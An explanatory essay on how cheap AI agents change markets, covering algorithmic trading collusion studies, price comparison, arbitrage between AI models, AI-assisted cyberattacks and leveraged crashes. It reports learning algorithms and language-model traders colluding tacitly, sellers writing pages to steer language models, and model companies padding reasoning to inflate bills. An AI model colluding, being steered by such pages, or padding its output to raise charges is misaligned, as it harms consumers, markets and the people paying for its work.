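Δ = (*B* − *B*ₙ)/(*B*ᴄ − *B*ₙ),

where *B* is the traders' combined order per $1 of news, *B*ₙ is its value under competition and *B*ᴄ its value in a cartel. In the middle row, *B* is 1.20, so the index is (1.20 − 1.41)/(1.06 − 1.41), or 0.6. An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel.

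Each cartel member has a reason to cheat. If one raises its order to 0.80 while the other stays at 0.53, the cheater earns 127 that period and the other earns 84. The threat of punishment can prevent this. If the other member responds by trading competitively for two periods, both earn 100 in each. Compared with cooperating, the cheater gains about 14 and then loses 12.5 twice, so it loses more than it gains.

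Dou and colleagues used Q-learning algorithms as the informed traders. Each algorithm keeps a table of how profitable each order size has been for each combination of last price, last value and current value. It starts by choosing order sizes at random and increasingly picks the one with the best record. The algorithms couldn't communicate and weren't programmed to cooperate, but they still earned more than competing traders would, for one of two reasons depending on the market.

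One reason is learned punishment. At first, large orders appear most profitable because rivals trade at random. Once every algorithm places large orders, prices respond strongly to news and profits fall. Through occasional experiments, the algorithms learn that small orders earn more after moderate price moves. They settle on small orders in those periods, which keeps price moves moderate. After a large price move, large orders have still earned more in the past, so all the algorithms trade aggressively for a while. An algorithm that cheats by placing large orders causes a large price move and so triggers this punishment, although no algorithm represents it as punishment.

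For this to work, the algorithms must be able to tell clearly from the price whether someone has cheated. Dou and colleagues found that the algorithms learned to punish cheating when there was little noise trading and many investors traded against price changes without regard to the news. When either condition failed, the algorithms couldn't reliably connect a price move to anyone's order.

They still traded timidly in many of those markets because they shared a learning error, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. Suppose a large order earns $10 on average and a small one $8, but noise trading can shift the large order's result by $20 either way. If bad luck pushes the algorithm's estimate for the large order below $8, it switches to small orders and stops collecting evidence about large ones. If good luck pushes the estimate above $10, it keeps placing large orders until ordinary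 results bring the estimate back down. Estimates that are too low therefore last longer than those that are too high. Each algorithm makes this mistake separately, and together they leave more of the news out of the price.

### Whether anyone enforces the result

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues describe traders with no agreement or intent. Their definition does stretch the ordinary meaning of the word. But the label matters less for prices than whether timid trading would last if one trader decided to trade more.

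Tran and Yu tested this by copying a running simulated market, forcing one trader in the copy to cheat for one period, and comparing its rival's behavior in the copy and the original. In a cartel, the rival should trade more aggressively and the cheater should end up worse off.

Tran and Yu's Q-learning traders reached a collusion index of 0.86, but when one cheated, its rival didn't react at all, and the cheater gained 23 per cent of a competitive period's profit. Algorithms that maximised only current-period profit, so that the threat of punishment could not influence them, traded even less aggressively, with an index of 1.24. The cause was a learning bias called over-pruning, which disappeared when Tran and Yu also updated the algorithms' estimates for orders the algorithms had not placed.

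This is consistent with the account of learned punishment, because Tran and Yu's market doesn't include the investors who trade against price changes, and Dou and colleagues predict that punishment can't work without them. With very little noise, the rival responded a little to cheating, but cheating was still profitable.

Tran and Yu also tested language models. In trading, none of the models punished a cheater unless prompted to. When Qwen3-8B traders could message each other, about four in five messages proposed acting together, but no trader threatened or punished another.

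Some language models still got high scores on the index because they followed a fixed rule. Two copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, were trained by reinforcement learning to trade against each other, and they learned to order exactly as many units as the value shown in the prompt. In the market where they learned this, the index was 1.18 and their profits were 15 per cent above the competitive level. The model followed the same rule when it traded alone. With half as much noise trading, the rule would give an index of about −1.7, which is far more aggressive than competition. A regulator who looked only at the index would therefore interpret the same rule as collusion in one market and reckless competition in the other.

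The largest model in the trading tests, GPT-5.5, ordered almost exactly the competitive amount. In a separate game where two firms set prices for customers, GPT-5.2 fully matched its rival's price cuts but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Tran and Yu tested only cheating that lasted one period, so they could have missed a strategy that punishes only repeated cheating.

### Two traders who both gain from a high price

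A market can also drift away from the right price because everyone in it already owns the asset. *The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) models one trader and one market maker, each of whom adjusts its strategy to increase its own wealth, with holdings valued at the latest market price. The trader decides how much to buy or sell, and the market maker decides how far the price moves after each trade.

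Suppose purchases and sales are equally likely, and each purchase raises the price by 2 per cent while each sale lowers it by 1 per cent. The price then rises by an average of 0.5 per cent per trade, without any news. At a price of $100, a trader with 40 shares gains an average of $20 per trade on paper, and a market maker with 60 shares gains $30. After 100 trades, the price would typically be about 63 per cent above the asset's value. Foscari and colleagues prove that a standard learning method, which keeps adjusting a strategy in whatever direction raises wealth, reaches strategies of this kind in finite time.

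The model has no outsider who could sell overpriced shares to the pair. It also rules out short selling, on the grounds that one trader's short position cancels another's long position across the market. Most important, nobody ever has to exchange the asset for what it is worth. In a prediction market, these paper gains would vanish on the settlement date. The result seems more relevant to thinly traded digital tokens, which have no settlement date and few people willing to bet against them.

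### Learning from each other's mistakes

In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) hid past trades from their AI traders to rule out collusion, but still found that the traders removed less of the market's inefficiency than they could have. The simulated market was built from data on ten large American companies, and public information partly predicted returns. One, two or five AI traders learned by trial and error to exploit this predictability, using neural networks that could choose any portfolio weight from 0 to 100 per cent. The researchers compared them with rational traders who understood exactly how the market worked.

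Public information predicted about 13 per cent of the variation in returns when neither kind of trader was present. With five AI traders whose combined wealth was a tenth of the company's market value, this fell to about 8 per cent. With five rational traders, it fell to between 4 and 5 per cent. The AI traders removed around two-fifths of the predictability, compared with around two-thirds for the rational traders.

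Gufler and colleagues emphasise a learning externality, in which each AI trader's experiments move prices and make it harder for the others to learn what works. The crowding theorem in "The Limits of AI Trading" assumes away most of this effect. An AI trader that trained alongside four rational traders earned 2.8 per cent more than one that trained alongside four other learners. But the externality was only part of the reason AI traders earned less than rational ones. With five traders and the largest amount of wealth, the average AI trader's return per period was 3.0 percentage points below the rational one's. Rivals' experiments lowered its return by 1.0 point, and the difficulty of finding the best response even to rivals with fixed strategies lowered it by 2.9. Having less efficient rivals raised it by 0.9.

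The AI traders were also poor at supplying liquidity. When someone sold shares for a temporary reason, a rational trader recognised that the price would recover and bought. The AI traders took the fall to mean that demand would stay weak for longer, and bought less. In the case with five traders and the most wealth, the sale moved the price further than it would have with no AI traders.

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) uses hourly cryptocurrency prices to compare learning agents with different goals, including an arbitrageur, a manipulator and a herd-follower that earned a bonus for following recent trends. The herd-follower had the most frequent spells of heavy losses, but they were short, while the manipulator had the rarest and longest. These results describe only the agents' own losses, because each agent trained alone and its orders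 couldn't move the price. The researchers ran each version once and judged the patterns partly by eye, and two of the arbitrageurs learned never to trade. The study proposes a way to measure such behaviour but can't yet show which kind of agent destabilises a market.

### How far this applies to language models and open markets

The simple learners in these simulations start with no knowledge of markets. Tran and Yu's Q-learning algorithms needed millions of periods of practice, and the way they learn from it causes over-pruning, in which they abandon large orders after a few bad results. A language model can reason about price impact before its first order, so it doesn't need to abandon large orders this way. Over-pruning could return if firms train agents by reinforcement learning.

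Language models appear to make other errors, such as following fixed rules, copying numbers from the prompt and failing to infer what others know. The evidence on whether they create bubbles is mixed. Galanis cites one experiment in which language models priced an asset near its true value in a setting where people usually produce a bubble, and another in which the outcomes ranged from accurate prices to bubbles. Ren and colleagues report that language models herded less than people did in a study by Federal Reserve researchers, while optimism spread and inflated prices in TwinMarket, a simulation with up to 1,000 agents.

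Most of the simulations also fix the number of traders, often at two. In the cartel from the table, each member orders 0.53 units. If a third trader with the same information enters and the market maker doesn't change its pricing rule, the newcomer's most profitable order is also 0.53 units. The price then moves 75 cents per $1 of news instead of 50, and each cartel member's profit halves. Even a newcomer that held back its orders as the cartel members do would bring the price closer to the news, because its orders add to theirs. If ten informed traders competed fully, the price would move about 91 cents per $1 of news.

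Only traders who can get the information can enter. If it comes from reading public documents, cheap AI agents make entry easy, and a few algorithms trading timidly couldn't keep the price from reflecting it for long. Timid trading could last if the information comes from private data, such as a firm's own customer orders, because cheaper analysis doesn't give newcomers that data.

Nobody yet knows how often either situation arises. Ren and colleagues found no study that documents coordination between different firms' agents in a live market, and none that applies the standard measures of herding to live AI traders.

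## Consumer markets and software security

Errors also survive outside financial markets when exploiting them costs more than it pays. Shops charge different prices for the same product because few buyers take the time to compare them. Criminals leave most software weaknesses alone because most attacks would cost more than they earned. AI agents lower the cost of comparing prices, which helps shoppers, and the cost of attacking software, which helps criminals.

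### Search costs and price dispersion

Price dispersion means sellers charge different prices for the same product. Much of it survives because of search costs, the time and effort a buyer spends to find another price. A search cost is a kind of analysis cost, and someone buying a single gas grill can't spread it over many purchases. Arbitrage rarely removes the price difference. If one shop sells the grill for $90 and another for $110, a reseller would lose most of the $20 to shipping and returns, so the gap closes only if buyers move to the cheaper shop.

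Suppose shops' prices for the grill range evenly from $90 to $110, and each quote takes time the buyer values at *s* dollars. If the best price so far is *p*, the next quote has a (*p* − 90)/20 chance of being lower, and would then save (*p* − 90)/2 on average, so another quote is worth (*p* − 90)²/40. The buyer should stop once that is less than *s*, which happens when *p* is below 90 + √(40*s*).

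| Cost of a quote | Highest price the buyer accepts | Average price paid | Average number of quotes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.50 | $100.00 | $95.00 | 2 |
| $0.40 | $94.00 | $92.00 | 5 |
| $0.10 | $92.00 | $91.00 | 10 |
| $0.01 | $90.63 | $90.32 | 32 |

Cutting the cost of a quote from $2.50 to 10 cents lowers the average overpayment from $5 to $1. Shops then have to answer five times as many requests.

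The calculation holds sellers' prices fixed. In practice, a shop charging $110 would lose nearly all its customers once search became cheap, so it would have to lower its price or make it harder to compare.

### How sellers responded to comparison sites

The internet mostly did not eliminate price dispersion, though many economists expected it to, as Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues recall in *The Coasean Singularity?* In theory, if buyers can compare two identical products for free, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other until the price equals the cost.

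Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied small firms selling computer parts through Pricewatch, a price-comparison site. Easy comparison made buyers of some products extremely sensitive to price, as theory predicts. But sellers also invested in obfuscation, practices that make prices harder to compare or make comparison hurt the seller less. One was add-on pricing, in which a firm advertises a cheap basic product and earns its profit on extras. Sara Ellison, in *Add-ons as an Obfuscation Strategy on the Internet*, describes it as a way to escape competition that would otherwise push prices down to cost.

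Suppose a part costs a shop $60. The shop lists it at $58 to reach the top of the price ranking, then offers visitors a better version, which costs the shop $66, for $80. If one customer in three upgrades, the shop loses $2 on each of the other two and makes $14 on the third, an average profit of $3.33 per customer. A rival that sells only the better version, for $72, would save upgraders $8, but many of them never see its listing because it ranks below the $58 part.

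An AI agent could look up the full price of the better version at every shop, and the $72 shop would win those customers. Agents should weaken any obfuscation that works by tiring people out, but sellers may switch to other tactics. The Incidental Economist's *Can shopping ever be easy?* mentions a theoretical model by Glenn Ellison in which technology that makes search easier can lead companies to obfuscate more.

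Shahidi and colleagues suggest two other reasons why price dispersion survived. First, people's time becomes more valuable as they become more productive, so they lose more by spending an hour comparing prices. This shouldn't apply to agents. Second, when products differ, easier search can raise prices and increase dispersion. Suppose an out-of-print local history is worth $5 to most people and $40 to one family. Without online search, a bookshop might sell it for $5 to whoever walks in. With online search, the family can find it, and the shop can charge $35. The higher price is not an error, because the book has reached the people who value it most. Agents could produce more dispersion of this kind by matching buyers to products more closely.

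### The case for a Coasean singularity

Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that the costs of using markets shape how people organise firms. These costs include learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking that the other side keeps to them. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could do all of this very cheaply. People often settle early because haggling takes time, but an agent could negotiate with many landlords at once and start looking for a summer rental 18 months ahead. Shahidi and colleagues think agents would reduce companies' excess profits most where those profits come from customers' mistakes, such as choosing the wrong phone contract for their usage.

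Agents would also create problems for one another. Each job applicant gains by having an agent send tailored letters to hundreds of employers, but employers must then sort through far more applications and may choose worse candidates. The letter is also no longer a sign that the applicant cared enough to write it. Arbitrage bots crowded the Base blockchain because each attempt likewise cost the sender almost nothing. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, now lets site owners charge agents for reading their pages.

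Some sellers already write web pages to influence language models, and Shahidi and colleagues expect them to find more sophisticated ways to obscure prices. An agent that knows its owner well can also be a liability. A seller that learns from the agent that its owner would pay $110 for a grill can charge nearly that instead of $90.

Getting access to platforms may be the hardest barrier for agents to overcome. Platforms already try to block outside agents with lawsuits, terms of service and instructions to bots, and a platform that offers its own agent can steer shoppers towards the products it prefers. Shahidi and colleagues see a case for both sides, since outside agents use data that platforms pay to collect, but blocking those agents can protect a monopoly. One of them, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has a stake in the dispute.

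Buyers also have to explain to an AI agent what they want. A home seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a home buyer may care about commuting time, schools, noise and dozens of other things. AI agents should therefore close price gaps sooner for standard goods like grills than for homes.

Shahidi and colleagues treat the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question. Evidence from simulations suggests it depends a lot on the agents. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), eleven models from four companies played merchants competing in auctions. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort, made $2,976. GPT-5.4 made $266 without extra reasoning and $1,936 at high effort. Total profit tracked profit per sale more closely than the number of auctions won, because some models won by charging too little.

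A weak selling agent therefore gives customers bargains at its owner's expense, and agents' mistakes may cause some price gaps. The effect of reasoning effort also suggests that whichever side pays for more computing could get the better deal.

### Arbitrage between AI models

The market for AI services also has price gaps. *Computational Arbitrage in AI Model Markets* (Olmedo, Schölkopf and Hardt, 2026) studies customers who pay up to a set budget for a solution that a computer can check. An arbitrageur who owns no model buys answers from several companies' models and sells solutions for less than the companies charge.

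Suppose a cheap model costs 10 cents per attempt and solves half of all tasks. An expensive one costs 60 cents and solves 80 per cent, including everything the cheap one can solve. A customer who uses only the expensive model pays an average of 75 cents per solved task. An arbitrageur can try the cheap model first and pay for the expensive one only if the first answer fails the check. This solves the same tasks at an average cost of 40 cents per attempted task, or 50 cents per solved task. If the arbitrageur charges 70 cents per solved task, the customer saves 5 cents and the arbitrageur keeps 20, a margin of 29 per cent.

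Olmedo and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek v3.2 on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Simple strategies earned net margins of up to 40 per cent, and strategies designed to work across different kinds of problem were also profitable. When several arbitrageurs competed, they lowered customers' prices and reduced the model companies' revenue. In the example, competition would push the price from 70 cents towards 50. Arbitrageurs also made it easier for small model companies to enter the market, because those companies could earn money sooner.

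The arbitrageur profits only if checking the work is cheap. Software often comes with tests that show whether a fix works, but someone has to judge whether a legal opinion is good enough, and that could easily cost more than the 25 cents the arbitrageur saves.

Model companies can also obscure what they are selling. Users pay for all the text a model generates while reasoning, including text they never see, so a company can increase the bill by making the model reason longer even if the answer barely improves. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) shows that competition does not in general lead profit-maximising companies to use the amount of reasoning that is best for society. An arbitrageur who charges per solution pays for this extra reasoning and so has an incentive to avoid companies that pad their bills.

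### Why most software weaknesses go unexploited

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, try to explain why most internet users seem to get through each year unharmed. People often say a computer system is only as secure as its weakest point, but if that were the whole story, far more people would suffer attacks.

A criminal who attacks a million people profits only if the successful attempts bring in more than all the attempts cost. This requires *yV* > *c*, where *y* is the share of targets on which the attack succeeds, *V* is the average gain from a success and *c* is the cost per target. If one target in 10,000 yields $500, the criminal must spend less than 5 cents on each target. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than those accounts would yield. Many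 attacks therefore lose money even though some of the targets would be very profitable.

*Plight of the Targeted Attacker* (Roitzsch, 2010) describes a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800, less than a thousandth of a cent per email. If a criminal had spent an hour on each target, with that time valued at the minimum wage, $2,800 would have covered only 386 people. Personalising the emails might have multiplied the response by 4.5, but it would have raised profits only if it added less than two or three thousandths of a cent to the cost of each email.

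The cost of attacking therefore protected many people with poor security, just as the analyst's $50 protected the error in the 98-cent contract. An AI agent costs more than a mass email but much less than an hour of someone's work, so some attacks that used to lose money should now be profitable.

### Attacks in the autumn of 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. The agency found that attackers were working faster, searching more thoroughly and spending less, but were not exploiting any new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Mistakes that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes.

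Three weeks earlier, officials had been more cautious. They said software companies were finding many weaknesses, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Part of the difference may be due to the time victims take to notice and report an attack.

Japan's data regulator received 830 breach reports in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, more than seven times the spring rate. The regulator received 2,094 reports between April and mid-October, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year.

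The count probably overstates the number of separate attacks, because one attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to report a breach. It also doesn't show how many attackers used AI, though many are thought to have. In 588 of the October cases, the breach affected fewer than 100,000 people. This is consistent with cheaper attacks reaching smaller targets, but small breaches may have been just as common in the spring.

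The language barrier also helped protect Japan, and AI directly lowers it. According to experts cited in *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026), AI agents and freely available hacking tools had made it easier for criminals to overcome that barrier and exploit outdated systems. A security executive attributed many of the attacks to well-known criminal groups, which suggests that existing criminals found more targets worth attacking.

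### Why exploitation doesn't correct the error

A trader who exploits a price gap helps to close it, but a software weakness that one criminal exploits remains available to the next, and every organisation that runs the same software may have it too. Competition does reduce some of the criminals' profits. Roitzsch notes that mass attacks increase the supply of stolen passwords, which lowers their value, but this doesn't make the victims any safer.

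The harm continues until someone repairs the weakness. Suppose a repair costs $500 and an attack would cost the owner $5,000. If the chance of an attack is 1 per cent a year, the expected loss is $50 a year, and an owner who plans to replace the system in a few years can reasonably leave it alone. If the chance rises to 20 per cent, the expected loss is $1,000 a year and the repair pays for itself in six months. Cheap attacks could therefore eventually lead owners to repair more weaknesses, much as cheap analysis leaves fewer price gaps. But owners may not realise that the odds have changed until attackers have hit many of them.

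Owners may also bear only part of the harm. If customers whose data leaks bear $4,000 of the $5,000 loss, the owner's expected loss at the higher rate of attack is $200 a year, and the repair looks much less urgent. In its *Cyber chief* announcement, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to old weaknesses.

AI makes repairs cheaper too. Martin reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in one month. But organisations still have to install the fixes, and NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do. One likely reason is that an attacker loses little if an agent breaks the target's systems, whereas a defender's agent could shut down the company it is meant to protect. Martin also reports that David Chismon,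 a senior technologist at the agency, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough.

Rewards for reporting software weaknesses can make the search for them work more like arbitrage. Many software companies pay outsiders who report a weakness privately, so the company can repair it before anyone is harmed. Cheap agents should find more weaknesses for the same reward. But a company that receives a thousand reports from agents must check them all to know which are worth paying for.

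## Crashes in automated and crowded trading

When competition shrinks a price gap, traders earn less on each trade, and many make up the difference by borrowing. If a gap that used to pay 50 basis points now pays 10, a fund needs positions five times as large to earn the same return on its investors' money. Cheap AI agents would probably shrink many gaps. If several funds then hold the same positions with borrowed money, a small loss can force all of them to sell at once.

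### How a small loss forces large sales

A fund's equity is the money that belongs to its investors, and its leverage is the value of its positions divided by its equity. Suppose five funds each have $1 billion of equity and $6 billion of positions, all in the same shares. If prices fall by 3 per cent, each fund loses $0.18 billion. That leaves it with $0.82 billion of equity and $5.82 billion of positions, so its leverage rises from 6 to 7.1. To return to 6, it must cut its positions to $4.92 billion by selling $0.90 billion of shares. Together the five funds sell $4.5 billion.

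A fund that keeps its leverage at *L* has to sell *L* − 1 dollars of shares for every dollar it loses. At a leverage of 2, the same fall in prices would make each of the five funds sell only $0.06 billion, or $0.3 billion in total. Tripling the leverage from 2 to 6 multiplies the forced sales by fifteen.

These sales lower prices further. If each $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.2 per cent, the first $4.5 billion lowers them by 0.9 per cent. That forces another $1.1 billion of sales, then about $0.26 billion more, and the process dies out. If each $1 billion lowered prices by 1 per cent, the second round of sales would be $5.5 billion, larger than the first.

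Funds may sell because their lenders or their own risk rules require it, or because clients withdraw money after a loss. They then have less money just when their trade looks more profitable, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model.

### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that choose shares by computer model lost money at a rate they had thought nearly impossible. Press reports soon put their losses for the month so far at 5 to 30 per cent. These funds bought some shares and shorted an equal value of others, so a fall in the whole market shouldn't have hurt them much, and share indices rose on the first two days of heavy losses.

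The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same kind in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. It profits when the previous day's price moves partly reverse. The average daily profit, before trading costs, had been falling for years, and they calculated how much leverage a fund would have needed to keep earning what it earned in 1998. Their leverage figures count both the shares bought and the shares shorted.

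| Year | Average daily return | Leverage needed to match 1998 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.5 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 |
| 2007, to August | 0.13% | 9.0 |

Khandani and Lo had no data on how much the funds borrowed, but they found that the money in hedge funds of this type had grown to more than $160 billion by the start of 2007.

Here is how the simulated strategy did in the week of the losses:

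| Day | Return at a leverage of 2 | Return at a leverage of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A fund that started at a leverage of 8 and kept its positions the same size in dollars would have lost 3.7 per cent over the four days. But its leverage would have reached 11 by Thursday evening, and its lenders might not have allowed that. A fund that cut its positions every evening to stay at 8 would have lost 7.4 per cent. If it had sold everything on Thursday evening, it would have missed the rebound and lost 25 per cent.

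Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund had suddenly sold its whole portfolio, perhaps to raise cash after losses on subprime mortgages. The rebound supports this, because prices would have stayed down if the sellers had known something bad about the companies. The simulated losses were also worst in several groups of mid-sized companies, the kind these funds preferred to trade. Other funds held similar portfolios because they had studied the same historical data, and many used the same commercial risk software.

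The same strategy had barely reacted in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing. Khandani and Lo suggest that it reacted more in 2007 because by then more firms traded both bonds and shares, more money followed these strategies, and funds borrowed more. Two episodes can't show how much each reason mattered.

Khandani and Lo called their first account tentative because it rests on a simulation. Lo was an executive at an investment firm, AlphaSimplex. Khandani and Lo (2011) returned to the question with transaction data in a second study of the same title. Their simulations pointed to a brief burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of Monday 6 August. They also concluded that market makers temporarily withdrew money starting on 8 August, leaving fewer buyers for the funds still selling.

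The three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's returns in 2006. A loss that large should essentially never happen, but the calculation ignores how many other funds held the same shares and how much they had borrowed.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in little more than half an hour. According to the official report, a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

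That rule treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when fast traders buy contracts and resell them seconds later, even if nobody wants to keep them. If this raises volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, the program sells 1,800 a minute instead of 900. It actually sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used records from the US futures regulator to track each of more than 15,000 accounts. It classed 16 as high-frequency traders, which had handled about a third of all trading over the previous three days. Yet as a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so the two groups together could absorb only a small part of the sale.

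Shortly before the low point, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts as prices fell further. But Kirilenko and colleagues found that their trading was related to price movements in the same way as on the previous three days. These traders had never been willing to hold many contracts, which hadn't mattered while other people were buying.

When buy orders had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. Futures prices then stabilised, and 23 minutes later they were nearly back to where they had started. Many individual shares kept falling after the pause. More than 20,000 trades, many of them for private investors, took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier.

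In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that a group that included arbitrageurs bought most of the difference. Their buying supported the futures price, but the arbitrageurs probably sold shares at the same time to protect themselves, which would have passed the selling on to the stock market. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the large seller's trades, argue that arbitrage between the two markets may have broken down during the crash.

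### Knight Capital

A faulty program can cause a crash even if nobody is short of money. The best-documented example involved Knight, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of American share trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, published its findings as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), and Knight settled without admitting or denying them.

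In July 2012, Knight installed new code on its order-routing servers to replace a function it had stopped using in 2003. A technician missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August, the setting that turned on the new code on seven servers turned on the old function on the eighth. The old function had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function, so the eighth server kept sending orders.

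In 45 minutes, Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million. In 37 of those stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. The losses brought the firm close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

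Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the error, and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it.

Knight bore most of the damage, and traders on the other side of its orders often got better prices as a result. AI agents could make such errors more widespread. If many firms run their agents on the same AI model, a flawed update could reach all of them on the same day.

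### Summer 2025 and July 2026

Crowded positions can also cause losses without a crash. Between 1 June and 25 July 2025, American shares rose by about 8 per cent, but Goldman Sachs estimated that hedge funds that trade shares by computer model lost 4.2 per cent. They lost a little on most days. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) found that heavily shorted shares rose strongly while the shares of profitable companies lagged, the opposite of what such funds typically bet on.

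MSCI, which sells risk models and crowding measures, also looked for signs that funds were leaving the same positions. When many funds hold the same group of shares, those shares tend to move together for reasons unrelated to the companies. These shared movements weakened during the summer, which suggests that funds were selling their holdings. Carolina Mandl of Reuters reported that funds were rapidly closing short positions to avoid further losses. To close a short position, a fund has to buy the shares back, which raises the price for every fund still short. MSCI didn't know what the funds held, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

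The losses were modest and partly temporary. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that quant funds recovered about 30 per cent of July's losses in the last week of the month. But crowded trades reversed again in October, when these funds fell 1.7 per cent, according to Hedgeweek's *Market reversals hit quant hedge funds*. A $20 billion Renaissance Technologies fund reportedly lost about 15 per cent by 10 October.

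Another episode came in the summer of 2026, when funds that trade by algorithm gave back a quarter of their gains for the year in about two weeks as chipmakers' shares swung widely, according to Mackenzie and Cooper's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*. Heavy borrowing by private investors in South Korea amplified many of the moves. Human stock-pickers rushed out of AI-related trades, and hedge funds' leverage fell to its lowest level in a year. Goldman Sachs' *Are hedge funds still bullish on AI stocks* also attributes hedge funds' moves to crowded trades and volatility. In this episode, "AI" refers to the shares that fell, and neither source blames AI agents.

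### What the episodes can establish

Each episode combined more than one cause, but the causes respond differently to cheap AI:

| Cause | Clearest case | What AI agents could change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leverage | August 2007 | Smaller gaps give funds more reason to borrow |
| Vanishing liquidity | May 2010 | Agents could find buyers faster, or stop buying together |
| Faulty software | Knight Capital | More firms would trade by program, but agents could also check orders |
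| Shared models | August 2007 and perhaps summer 2025 | Many traders could depend on a few AI models |

These cases show that each mechanism can operate, but they are a poor guide to how often it does. Khandani and Lo's simulation covered almost 13 years and produced one week like that of August 2007. If the risk had been constant, one such week would be consistent with a rate anywhere from once every two or three years to once every 500 years. But the risk probably wasn't constant, since leverage seems to have risen.

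The choice of cases also exaggerates the danger, because researchers study the days when prices collapsed and nobody keeps a list of the large sales that arbitrageurs absorbed. The programs of 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules, whereas an AI agent told to sell 75,000 contracts might notice that the price had become unreasonable and wait. It might also conclude that everyone else was selling and sell faster.

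### Many agents, few models

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports that the committee expects AI risks to increase, perhaps rapidly, and has asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank is running simulations of herding, in which many traders sell at once because others are selling or because they react alike. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes the deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, who is concerned about agents that "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers" during market stress.

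In November, committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the committee's concern about agents at different institutions responding to similar information.

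Agents that make the same mistakes can cause much larger sell-offs than agents that make independent ones, even if both groups sell the same amount on average. Suppose 100 agents read the same headline, and each has a 5 per cent chance of misreading it as bad news and selling $10 million of shares. If their mistakes are independent, about five agents sell, for a total of $50 million, and more than 15 sell less than once in 10,000 headlines. If all 100 use the same model and make the same mistakes, nobody sells after about 19 of every 20 headlines, and all of them sell after the other one, for a total of $1 billion.

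Different models learn from much of the same text, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. If they were, three equally popular models would all misread the same headline only once in 8,000.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier 2026) gives an example of a mistake that many models could share. A trading system trained on decades of falling interest rates might learn just to hold long-term bonds, because that had always made money. It would keep holding them when rates rose. Other systems trained on the same decades could learn to do the same, and they would all lose money together.

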